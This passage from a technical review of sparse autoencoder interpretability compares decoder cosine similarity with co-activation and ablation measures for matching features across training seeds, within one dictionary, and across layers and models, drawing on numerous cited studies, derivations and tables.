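The two thresholds are not equally strict. The average feature in these SAEs fires on a quarter of all tokens, so even unrelated features can have an activation cosine of up to about 0.25. Pearson correlation removes this effect and still averages 0.48, against a chance level near zero. The nearest of 64 random vectors in 64 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.29, so the observed decoder cosine of 0.435 is only 1.5 times chance. Firing patterns therefore recur across these training runs more clearly than decoder vectors do, but the SAEs are tiny and unusually dense, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

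Such missed pairs are possible even when both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves for activations that all lie along one direction $v$. To reconstruct $av$ with $a > 0$, one SAE can use two features with decoder vectors $\cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both fire with activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. A second SAE can do the same with a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. The features of both SAEs then fire on the same inputs in the same proportions, so every activation cosine is 1, but the decoder cosines between the SAEs are all $\cos^2\theta$, which is 0.03 at $\theta = 80°$.

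An L1 penalty would strongly discourage this arrangement, because the activations sum to $5.8a$ instead of $a$. TopK has no such penalty and only loses one of its $k$ places.

In the ICML study, decoder agreement was higher than activation agreement, the opposite of the TinyStories result. Decoder cosine therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how many firing patterns recur.

Studies agree more on which kinds of features fail to recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates the chance that each feature has a similar one in another run, and reports that the stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. Using activation cosine, Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 features on three larger models. Features that carried about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement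 between runs, while those that carried about 50% accounted for only 16% to 29%. A change of seed therefore affects a model's strongest features less than the overall shared fraction suggests.

### How much the evaluation text matters

Decoder cosine gives the same result for family and animal stories because it depends only on the decoder weights. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether activation-based agreement differs between the two topics, using 768 passages on each. They set the penalty for moving weight between two features to $2(1-\rho_{\text{act}})$, which ranges from 0 for features with proportional activations to 2 for features that never fire together.

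The average cost was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories, a difference of 0.026 with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.030. All ten pairs of runs agreed less well on family stories. With 20 seeds, the difference was again 0.026, and the interval still excluded zero after allowing for variation between seeds. The absolute costs are harder to interpret because the method spreads each feature's weight over several partners, so even comparing an SAE with itself gave a cost of about 0.38. Without the spreading, the costs were 0.691 and 0.713, a similar difference.

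About 64% of the difference between topics came from the energy weights and 36% from changes in activation cosine. Features that already matched poorly had more energy in family stories. Decoder cosine alone can't reflect either effect. A version that weighted each feature by its energy could reflect the first, but it would require running the model on the text. Without energy weights, the difference nearly disappears. The one-to-one activation cosine changed by only 0.0005 between topics, and its interval included zero.

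The topic difference also did not appear consistently in larger models. With ten seeds and a width of 3,072, the intervals for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M all included zero. In GPT-2 Small with five seeds, matched features still fired less similarly on family stories, but a shift in the weights cancelled the change. The share of a feature's weight that went to particular partners also differed between topics in 70 of 120 tests. A stable average can therefore hide changes in individual matches, which matter to a researcher tracking one feature.

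All of this evidence, including the tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, comes from children's stories. Among these stories, the choice of measure matters far more than the choice of text. Changing the topic moved the overall cost by less than 3%, while changing the measure moved the shared fraction in TinyStories-1M from 1% to about 30%. Comparing prose with code could easily produce a larger shift than changing the topic did, since some features would hardly fire on one of the two.

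### Whether independence from the text is a merit

Decoder cosine doesn't depend on the evaluation text, which is useful when checking whether two runs learned the same directions. Two laboratories with the same SAEs will compute the same value, and neither can change it by choosing convenient documents. The decoder vectors still depend on the training text, but they are fixed once training ends.

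Measuring co-activation requires choosing documents, and a poor sample can give a wrong answer with high apparent confidence. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a collection in which one document in 200 was of a rare type with a large effect on the scores. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no document of that type, and the 95% confidence bands were wrong for all 145. Overall, the bands were correct in only 27.5% of samples, compared with 92.5% when each sample had 1,024 documents. Decoder cosine avoids this problem only because it doesn't estimate how features behave on the documents.

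Decoder cosine does not depend on the text being analyzed, which is a defect when someone wants to replace one feature with another. Suppose a researcher has used a feature to flag medical advice and wants to use its counterpart from a new training run. The two features need to fire on the same medical text, but their decoder cosine could be 0.9 even if they agreed on news articles and disagreed on medical ones. The researcher needs the activation cosine on medical text, and preferably on general text too, to show whether the agreement is specific to the domain.

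## Features within one SAE: groups, near-duplicates and opposites

When features from two different SAEs have nearly parallel decoder vectors, it is usually because both SAEs learned the same feature. This is less likely within one SAE, because a second copy takes up a place in the dictionary without improving the reconstruction. High decoder cosine has other causes here, and the relationship between decoder cosine and firing is different for large groups of loosely related features, near-duplicates and features that point in opposite directions.

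### Groups that fire in the same passages

Li and colleagues asked whether features that tend to fire in the same documents also have similar decoder vectors. They used a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 41. They counted co-firing within 256-token blocks, taking at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text.

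They ran spectral clustering with each of their five measures: Jaccard, overlap, phi, simple matching and Dice, which is $2c/(a+b)$. This method divides items into a chosen number of groups so that similar items tend to end up together. When they used phi and two groups, one group was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split in two, one for short messages and dialogue and the other mainly for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures.

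Li and colleagues then compared these groups with the decoder vectors. First, they clustered the features by decoder cosine and measured how well the two sets of groups matched using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. Second, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's group from its decoder vector, and tested it on the other 20%. Phi gave the best match in both tests. Its adjusted mutual information was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels, and its classifier accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random vectors in place of the decoder vectors.

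### How strong the agreement is

These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship. Li and colleagues plot the adjusted mutual information and the classifier's accuracy without stating the values in the text, so we can only estimate them by working backwards from the two significance figures. With 16,384 features, the adjusted mutual information for shuffled labels is almost always close to zero. For three groups of equal size, its standard deviation is less than 0.0001, and 954 standard deviations come to about 0.075. We would get that value if 53% of the features fell into matching groups, compared with 33% by chance. For ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations would come to about 0.16.

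The classifier seems to have done better. If there were three equal groups, 74 standard deviations above chance would mean it placed about 94% of the held-out features correctly. With ten equal groups, it would be about 49%, compared with 10% for guessing. These conversions are rough because the real groups are not exactly equal. The gap between the two tests makes sense because the classifier could learn which directions distinguish code from prose, while decoder cosine gives every direction the same weight. A decoder vector may therefore contain a lot of information about where its feature fires, even if plain cosine recovers only some of it.

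Neither test is strong evidence about individual pairs. With three equal groups, about 45 million pairs of features would share a group. Suppose every feature in the code group had a component of 0.3 along a shared "code" direction and was otherwise unrelated to the others. Any two would have a decoder cosine of about 0.09, which is enough for clustering to find the group and for a classifier to recognise its members. But within the group, decoder cosine would not predict which features fire together most often.

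The paper's only check on pairs, in an appendix, plots the phi coefficient between each feature and its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, with a random feature for comparison. Features with higher decoder cosine had higher phi, but the trend was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. Li and colleagues note that many features in early layers correspond to a single token, which may explain the weaker trend. For example, features for "big" and "large" could easily have similar decoder vectors, but a text that uses one word doesn't necessarily use the other. Because the check starts from the nearest neighbours by cosine, it can't find pairs that fire together but have dissimilar decoder vectors.

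### What a 256-token window measures

Counting co-activation by block tests whether two features appear in the same kind of passage, not whether they respond to the same token. Suppose one block in ten contains Python code, and each of those blocks has four "def" keywords and four "return" keywords. A feature for "def" and a feature for "return" never fire on the same token, so their phi coefficient is just below 0 when counted by token, but it is 1 when counted by block.

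A wider window also produces more co-firing by chance. With an L0 of 41 and 16,384 features, the average feature fires on 0.25% of tokens. If those firings were spread evenly through the text, the feature would appear in 47% of blocks. Two unrelated features of this kind would have the following scores:

| Measure | Single tokens | Blocks of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Overlap | 0.003 | 0.47 |
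| Phi | 0 | 0 |

The true block scores are probably lower, because real firings bunch together and Li and colleagues ignored activations of 1 or less. But chance still raises every measure that doesn't correct for it, which may be why the phi coefficient matched the decoder vectors best.

Blocks are too long to be useful for features that fire very often. A feature that fires on 5% of tokens, spread evenly, would be missing from fewer than one block in 200,000. Phi is then calculated from data with almost no variation, however much the feature's firing varies from one token to the next.

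So the agreement that Li and colleagues found is evidence that decoder cosine reflects shared subject matter, but much weaker evidence that features with similar decoder vectors fire on the same tokens. This agreement fits the results of Prieto and colleagues, whose toy networks gave similar directions to words that appeared in the same passages.

### A dictionary trained in groups

In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse pattern in a dictionary for images. Their method takes embeddings, the vectors a vision model uses to summarise whole images, and rebuilds each one as a sum of atoms, which play the role of decoder vectors. Every atom belongs to a group for one labelled concept, such as "animal" or "vehicle", and each group has 5 to 20 atoms.

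Training minimises the reconstruction error under two constraints:

$$\min_{B,\,A \ge 0} \|X - BA\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_j^i = 0 \text{ if image } i \text{ lacks label } j$$

$X$ contains the embeddings, $B$ the atoms and $A$ their activations. $\alpha_j^i$ is the part of $A$ that belongs to group $j$ on image $i$. Every animal atom must stay at zero if the image shows no animal, but any number of them can be active without penalty if it does.

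Li, Phan and colleagues tested whether the groups would still appear without the labels by estimating the activations again for a separate set of images, using a greedy method that adds one atom at a time. Atoms from the same group were generally active together more often than atoms from different groups. Yet atoms within a group were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.056 ± 0.062, compared with 0.000 ± 0.134 across groups.

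The training objective encourages atoms in the same group to be perpendicular. When an image contains an animal, the animal atoms reconstruct it jointly, and an atom parallel to one already in use would not reduce the error further. Perpendicular atoms cover more of the differences between animals. The dictionary-learning version of the method also helps by starting each group with exactly perpendicular vectors.

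Atoms from different groups need less separation, since the labels often switch one of the groups off. For example, "vehicle" and "outdoor" might each need an atom for the look of a street. This would explain why cosines vary more between groups than within them. If both sets of cosines were normally distributed, about 7% of pairs from different groups would exceed 0.2, but almost no pairs from the same group would. Searching for co-firing atoms by picking the highest cosines would therefore mostly find pairs that don't fire together.

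The result may not hold for an ordinary SAE, which has no labels and has a sparsity penalty that discourages features from firing together. But Costa and Tolooshams' analysis of SAEs with a shared encoder and decoder is consistent with it, since training pushed features apart when they were active on the same input.

The two teams also used different windows. An image embedding is a single input, like the activation for one token, whereas Li and colleagues counted over blocks of text. Both results could therefore hold in the same SAE. Features about related subjects might have slightly similar decoder vectors, while features active on the same token have nearly perpendicular ones. Computing phi on both tokens and blocks for one SAE would test this.

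### Near-duplicates that never fire

Other pairs are at the opposite end of the scale, with a decoder cosine close to 1. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) looked for such pairs because they suspected that SAEs might use many features to represent a single feature manifold, a property that varies along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. In a toy experiment, an SAE trained on points from a circle covered it with features that each fired on their own arc. With 24 evenly spaced features, neighbours would have a decoder cosine of 0.97 even though they respond to different stretches of the circle, so features like these could be false matches in a real SAE.

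Michaud and colleagues then examined Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The features' nearest neighbours were much closer than random vectors would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one of these SAEs, with about 262,000 features, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired in more than 250 million tokens.

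Many of the live features in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they wonder whether closely spaced features in the SAE at some point covered a manifold, and whether the sparsity penalty then stopped one feature from firing in each pair that came too close.

These pairs have some of the highest decoder cosines in the SAE but no co-activation, so their activation cosine is undefined. Anyone who cleans up a dictionary by deleting one feature from each close pair might delete the live feature and keep the dead one. Checking each feature's firing frequency first would prevent this. The check takes one pass over the text and no comparison of pairs, and Neuronpedia already publishes these frequencies for Gemma Scope.

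The finding comes from one SAE and a tiny fraction of its features. Near-duplicates were more common in a 7,680-feature SAE that Michaud and colleagues trained on Inception-v1, an image model. They suggest these could be copies, which an L1 penalty hardly discourages. Copies could well fire together. Two features with a cosine of 0.97 might therefore always fire together, fire on neighbouring inputs, or include one that never fires.

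### Opposite pairs

When the points in the toy experiments also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped covering the surface with features and used about two per dimension, probably one for each direction along it, because a feature's activation can't be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found such opposite pairs in language models, among dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens.

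The researchers gave each feature a score based on its encoder weights $w$ and decoder vector $d$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This held in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The score is high when both cosines are near −1 or both are near 1, so it can't distinguish opposites from duplicates. Sun and colleagues therefore checked the cosines separately. Scores close to 1 came only from pairs with both cosines near −1, and they saw no nearly identical dense pairs.

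Features with opposite encoders should rarely fire together, because whatever raises the input to one lowers the input to the other. Both can fire on the same token only if their offsets and thresholds allow their active ranges to overlap. Sun and colleagues don't report how often both fire, but they describe pairs in the middle layers that often switch which feature is active when the text changes topic. In one text, the first feature seemed to fire on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer.

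The sign of the decoder cosine matters for such a pair. If the members never fire together, their activation cosine is 0, as it is for any two features that don't overlap. Phi and Pearson correlation can be negative, but noticeably so only for dense features. Phi is −0.67 if each member fires on 40% of tokens, but −0.001 if each fires on 0.1%. Like these measures, a signed decoder cosine near −1 indicates that the features don't fire together. Taking its absolute value, as Song and colleagues' score does, would falsely match the pair.

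For other purposes the absolute value is useful, because the two features are halves of one quantity. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a position along a line. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the combined activation of one opposite pair closely followed the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token.

Measuring co-activation over long windows can also be misleading for opposite pairs. If each feature fires on more than 10% of tokens, both will often fire somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Counting by blocks would then record them as co-occurring, even if they were never active on the same token.

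### Decoder cosine as a measure of redundancy

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that an SAE should have one feature for each concept, and they treat two features as redundant if their decoder cosine reaches 0.7. Across more than 600 SAEs, they found that redundancy was concentrated in the features that account for the largest share of total activation. In the median SAE, a feature in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

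Zhang and Wang considered encoder similarity as an alternative but rejected it, partly because a model's activations cluster around a common mean direction. An encoder vector close to that direction would respond to nearly every token, so sparsity forces encoder vectors to be almost perpendicular to it. Zhang and Wang conclude that encoder vectors can't reliably point along the concepts they detect.

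The offsets weaken this argument. In the SAE equation that Zhang and Wang use, the encoder subtracts one offset from the activation and adds another after the multiplication, and either could cancel most of a component that all activations share. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that an encoder vector is a poor description of a concept. Encoder vectors could still work well for comparing when two features fire.

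Their second reason is that training should already remove features with the same encoder. Two such features fire on the same inputs with the same strength, so a single feature with decoder vector $d_i + d_j$ could replace them. The reconstruction would be identical, and the sparsity penalty would be smaller.

That is true if the penalty counts active features. With an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length 1, merging two features that each have activation $a$ reduces the penalty from $2a$ to $a\sqrt{2+2c}$, where $c$ is the cosine between their decoder vectors. The reduction is 29% for perpendicular vectors, as calculated earlier, but only 2.5% when $c$ is 0.9 and zero when $c$ is 1. The pressure to merge is therefore weakest for features that duplicate each other in both encoder and decoder. The rare features in Nanda's replication are a different kind of counterexample, since they remained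 separate after training despite having nearly identical encoder directions. They fired so seldom that merging them would have reduced the penalty very little.

Zhang and Wang's claim that the usual objective doesn't penalise similar decoder vectors is better supported. One result is what they call feature sharding, where several features add nearly the same direction in different contexts. For instance, an SAE might have one feature for colour in some kinds of sentence and another for colour elsewhere, but no general colour feature. The sibling features produced by splitting would look much like sharded features.

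Zhang and Wang give an example of two features from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The two features have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.019. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder vector to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active. Both additions made the same target word more likely, and the changes they caused had a cosine of 0.94. In this example, decoder cosine is a very poor proxy for co-activation but a fair guide to the features' effects.

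On average across the SAEs, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder vectors fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's firings fell mostly within the other's. These figures suggest that false matches are more common within an SAE than between two SAEs of different widths, where Leask and colleagues found an R² of 0.87 between decoder cosine and activation similarity. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but we should expect a difference in this direction. Many close pairs between two SAEs are copies of the same feature, whereas copies that fire together are less useful within one SAE, so features that fire in different contexts can make up more of its close pairs.

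To check whether decoder cosine tracks meaning, Zhang and Wang compared it with the similarity of the features' written explanations and found a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation is only moderate, and like the ratings Song and colleagues collected, it is only indirect evidence about when features fire.

The method handles dead neighbours well because it leaves out every feature that never fires in the sample. Finding those features requires running the model, so the measure isn't computed from weights alone. Opposite pairs don't count as redundant, because the cosine keeps its sign. That is reasonable if the goal is to find features the SAE could do without, since neither member of an opposite pair can replace the other.

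By the same reasoning, many of the pairs that count as redundant are not safe to prune. The feature for "the" did not fire in 50 of the 57 cases where the feature for possessives did, so deleting the possessives feature would lose its direction in those 50 cases. Removing the duplication without that loss would require a merged feature with a new encoder that fires in both contexts. Deletion is more plausible for the 15.3% of pairs in which one feature fires mostly where the other does, and identifying those pairs requires firing data.

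## Features in different layers or models, and tests by ablation

Nearly all the comparisons so far were between SAEs for the same layer of the same model, so their decoder vectors share one set of axes. Adjacent layers share their axes only approximately, and separately trained models don't share them at all. Comparing layers also raises the question of whether one feature causes another to fire. Neither decoder cosine nor co-activation measures this, so several studies check them against ablation.

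### Why decoder cosine weakens with distance

The layers of a language model pass information through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer's attention and MLP blocks add their outputs. If no block changes the direction that represents a property, the SAEs at successive layers can learn almost the same decoder vector for it. But a block can also cancel that direction and write the property in a new one, or add related information that the next SAE combines with the property into a single feature.

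Small changes in a feature's decoder vector can accumulate across layers. Suppose the vector has a cosine of 0.9 with its counterpart in the next layer, and the component added at each layer is perpendicular to all the earlier vectors. After $k$ layers the cosine with the original is $0.9^k$, which is 0.66 after four layers and 0.35 after ten. The feature could still fire on the same tokens with the same strengths, so its activation cosine would stay at 1 even though its decoder cosine would fall below a cut-off of 0.7 after four layers.

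In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues match features in each layer with those in the next and link the matches into a chain, which avoids comparing distant layers directly. This still requires vectors of the same kind. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs reconstruct vectors with 2,048 entries and its residual-stream SAEs reconstruct vectors with 2,304, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares features across layers as distributions instead of single vectors.

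### Pairing features across models

Decoder cosine can't compare features from separately trained models, whose activations often don't even have the same number of entries. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compare pairs such as Pythia-70m (512 entries) and Pythia-160m (768). They run both models on the same text and pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlate most with its own. Both models must use the same tokenizer so that their activations line up token by token.

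Lan and colleagues then test whether the paired decoder vectors have the same arrangement in both models. In one of their methods, representational similarity analysis, they compute the distances between all the decoder vectors in one SAE, do the same for their partners in the other, and correlate the two lists. Rotating either model's axes doesn't change these distances. The distance between two decoder vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is their decoder cosine, so the method tests whether features with similar decoder vectors in one model have partners with similar decoder vectors in the other.

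In the middle layers, the paired features scored well above randomly paired ones. This is evidence that co-activation and decoder geometry agree, even where the cosine between two features is undefined. However, Lan and colleagues kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five top-activating tokens, and dropped features for things like punctuation and padding. Dropping those features raised the scores considerably, so the result describes pairs that already looked well matched.

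### Activation measures between adjacent layers

In GPT-2 Small, Balcells and colleagues compared features in adjacent layers using Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity and two one-way measures. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings in which the later one also fires. Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings in which the earlier one also fires. The larger of the two is the overlap coefficient.

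Some features pass through several layers almost unchanged. A feature for panic and anxiety has a counterpart in each SAE from the first to the sixth, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between each feature and the next. But with a correlation cut-off of 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. Balcells and colleagues chose this strict cut-off by judging whether written explanations of paired features meant the same thing.

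The one-way measures gave the clearest relationships between the meanings of features, though this was judged only by manual inspection. For example, a feature for Estonia in one layer had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two features in the layer before, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia, which resembles a logical AND. Pearson and Jaccard are less suited to finding such relationships because both give a lower score when the broad feature also fires elsewhere.

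Balcells and colleagues abandoned decoder cosine early. They expected it to work to some extent because layers share the residual stream, but noted that the stream's organisation may change and that decoder weights do not depend on the text. They describe their early results as unpromising but give no numbers, and suggest that combining geometry with activation statistics might work better. This is weak evidence against decoder cosine. In three groups of features that they found from co-activation alone, features from the same layer had decoder cosines of at least 0.75, although the groups were chosen as examples.

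Another of their checks relied on directions staying the same. To see whether features that disappeared were still present but missing from the next SAE, they projected that SAE's reconstruction error onto the old decoder vectors. They found no trace of the features, but a feature that had rotated and that the next SAE had failed to capture would also have left no trace.

Balcells and colleagues then tested whether their activation measures predicted causal effects between features. They sampled pairs across the range of scores for each measure, ablated the earlier feature and recorded the average change in the later one. The effect rose with all four measures, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard. Redundancy may explain part of this. If two earlier features can each activate a third, removing one changes little. Differences in scale may also contribute, because they measured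 the change in raw activation units, and features differ widely in how strongly they activate. They did not test decoder cosine in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether it predicts ablation effects better than the activation measures do.

### Tracing features by decoder cosine

Laptev and colleagues argue for decoder cosine. For each residual-stream feature in Gemma 2 2B, they find the closest decoder vector in each of three other SAEs, which cover the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. If only the earlier residual stream has a close match, the feature was probably carried over. If only the MLP output has one, the MLP probably created the feature.

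To check whether these matched features fire together, they took 5,000 tokens from four datasets and recorded, for each active feature, which of its three matches were also active. The cosines differed significantly between the resulting groups. They concluded that decoder cosine is a good proxy for activation correlation.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because Laptev and colleagues report how often differences were statistically significant, not how strongly the two measures correlate. The tests were very sensitive. In 72% of them, MLP cosines differed significantly between features with only their MLP match active and features with both their MLP and attention matches active, even though the MLP match was active in both groups. Most commonly, none of the three matches was active. Laptev and colleagues suggest that sporadic firing or matching errors could explain this. Some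 of these features may also have had no close match, so they may not all be false matches.

Their ablation test supports decoder cosine more directly. In layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed the matches of 13,106 active features to see whether the features stopped firing. Removing the closest match worked much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the ranking by cosine contains causal information. But they counted only cases where the match was active, so firing data had already filtered out many false matches. In most cases they had to remove all the active matches to turn a feature off. Even that often failed, which they take as a sign that their method misses some causes.

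Laptev and colleagues also compared their method with one-to-one matching by weights, the approach of *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024). Converting features from layer 14 to layer 15 with the closest decoder vector explained more variance than one-to-one matching. They did not compare their method with matching by activations, which would have been more useful here. *Mechanistic Permutability* reports that matching becomes harder when more than 100 features are active, so a high L0 may reduce the accuracy of any such method.

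When steering the model, suppressing features along chains of matches reduced text about physics more effectively than suppressing only the ten features where the chains began. The researchers also checked the features' descriptions when choosing them, so this did not test cosine alone.

Meaning can drift across layers, so features linked by decoder cosine need not respond to the same text. For example, one chain of linked features leads from a feature for London in layer 12 back to features for fashion in earlier layers. This may explain why Chalnev and colleagues found that steering with the London feature produced text about fashion.

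### Causes that decoder cosine misses

Droste and colleagues tested decoder cosine on groups of three features in Pythia-160M. Each group has a state feature from the residual stream after layer 7, an update feature from the MLP output of layer 8, and a target feature from the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for cases where the state and update features together predict the target better than either does alone.

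Their score is the target's average activation when both features are active, minus its averages when each is active, plus its overall average, all divided by the target's standard deviation. If those four averages are 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, the numerator is 2.5. After filtering the candidates, they ablated each update feature at tokens where both it and the state feature were active. They called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

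| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Candidates tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 (14.5%) | 12,139 (40.5%) |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder vector with those of the state and update features. The cut-off of 0.7 misses most of the strong effects in Pythia and more than half of those in Gemma. But a high cosine between update and target was a fairly reliable sign of a strong effect in Pythia. Of the 3,211 candidates at or above 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) had strong effects, compared with about 14% of the rest. Those 2,254 are only 6% of all the strong effects in Pythia.

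Droste and colleagues used activation statistics to choose which candidates to test. They began with 199 million triples, keeping the combinations with the largest products of the state's activation, the update's activation and the MLP's change to the target. This excluded pairs of features that never fire together, however similar their decoder vectors. The 70.2% is therefore the success rate only for high-cosine pairs that this search found, and the 88.0% is a share only of the effects it found. The search also predicted causal effects poorly in Pythia, where more than 85% of the filtered candidates had no strong effect.

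The ranking did better near the top. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues ablated state features and measured the effect on update features. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 3,765 (91.9%) had strong effects. The paper reports no decoder cosines for these pairs.

There is a simple reason why a feature can cause another without resembling it. The MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream from which the target's encoder reads. Removing update feature $u$ therefore changes the input to target feature $t$ by

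$$-h_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u)$$

where $h_u$ is the update's activation, $d_u$ its decoder vector and $w_t$ the target's encoder weights. Decoder cosine uses the target's decoder vector in place of $w_t$ and ignores $h_u$. The product $w_t \cdot d_u$ also comes from weights alone and should be a better way to shortlist causes, so the result counts against comparing decoders with decoders rather than against using weights.

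The definition of a strong effect also matters. If the standard deviation is taken over all tokens, including those where the target is silent, it is small for a rare feature. The average feature in these Pythia SAEs fires on 0.3% of tokens. If such a feature always fires with the same strength, two standard deviations are only 11% of that strength. Some updates that count as causes may therefore contribute only a little to the target, and there is little reason to expect a minor contributor to point in the same direction as the target.

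The Gemma check is more favourable to decoder cosine. The 30,000 candidates with the highest cosine between update and target included 68.2% of the known strong effects, whereas only 46.4% of those effects had at least one cosine of 0.7 or higher. Ranking by the cosine between state and target recovered only 13.8%. If both lists came from the 231,198 filtered candidates, choosing 30,000 candidates at random would have recovered about 13%. The low recovery from the state cosine is unsurprising, since the ablation removed the update and not the state. The check covered only the highest-ranked candidates, so it doesn't show how much decoder cosine would miss across the whole set.

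### A toy model with known features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested decoder cosine where the true features were known. A small network compressed 32 features into eight numbers and kept 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the compressed vectors, one with four active features per input and a worse one with 13, and matched each true feature to the closest decoder vector. Bal then ablated each match and divided the drop in the true feature by the average change in the others, a ratio Bal calls ablation specificity.

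Across both SAEs, cosine had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of this ratio. A rerun on only the pairs where the match fired gave 0.859 for the better SAE and 0.471 for the worse one, but this left out the cases where cosine fails completely. These figures are rough because each SAE had only about 20 pairs and one training run. They also concern how well an SAE feature matches a true one, not how similar two SAE features are.

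In the first run, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) in the worse SAE never fired when their true feature was present alone. Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features with a cosine of at least 0.90. But an SAE with these settings recovered only about 11% of the true features at that cosine, so most of the 17 can't have reached it. In the rerun, 18 matches reached 0.90, and three of those never fired when their true feature was present alone.

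The most striking failures had absolute cosines of almost 1 and occurred even in the better SAE. They involved pairs of true features that pointed in opposite directions. The SAE had one feature for each pair, which fired for only one of the two true features, but Bal matched it to both by using the absolute value of the cosine. A signed cosine near −1 would have revealed the problem without any ablation. Steering the model in the negative direction of the SAE feature's decoder vector still strongly raised the true feature for which it never fired. Decoder geometry can therefore correctly predict the effect of adding a direction without indicating when the SAE feature will detect that direction.

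Bal also tried the method on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are in language models.

### Whether removing either feature has the same effect

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the two measures more directly, in vision models. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched features one-to-one by decoder cosine. Li then removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

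The share of pairs that passed was 12% for DINOv2 layer 6, 41% for SigLIP layer 11 and 70% for DINOv2 layer 11, where the SAEs were half as wide. Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, but at DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed.

At the layer where the ablation takes place, the relative difference depends on both measures:

$$\epsilon = 1 + r^2 - 2r\,s_{\text{dec}}\,\rho_{\text{act}}$$

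Here $r$ is the strength of the second feature relative to the first, where strength is the square root of energy. Even with the most favourable $r$, the difference can fall to a quarter only if the product of decoder cosine and activation cosine is at least 0.87. Two features with identical decoder vectors and an activation cosine of 0.8 would miss this threshold, as would two that fire identically but have a decoder cosine of 0.8.

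Li used these quantities to predict which pairs would pass on new images. The table gives the number of wrong predictions out of 2,560 pairs in each setting.

| Basis of the prediction | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder and encoder cosine | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Activation cosine | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Activation cosine and relative strength | 33 | 54 | 37 |
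| Decoder cosine, activation cosine and relative strength | 42 | 27 | 28 |

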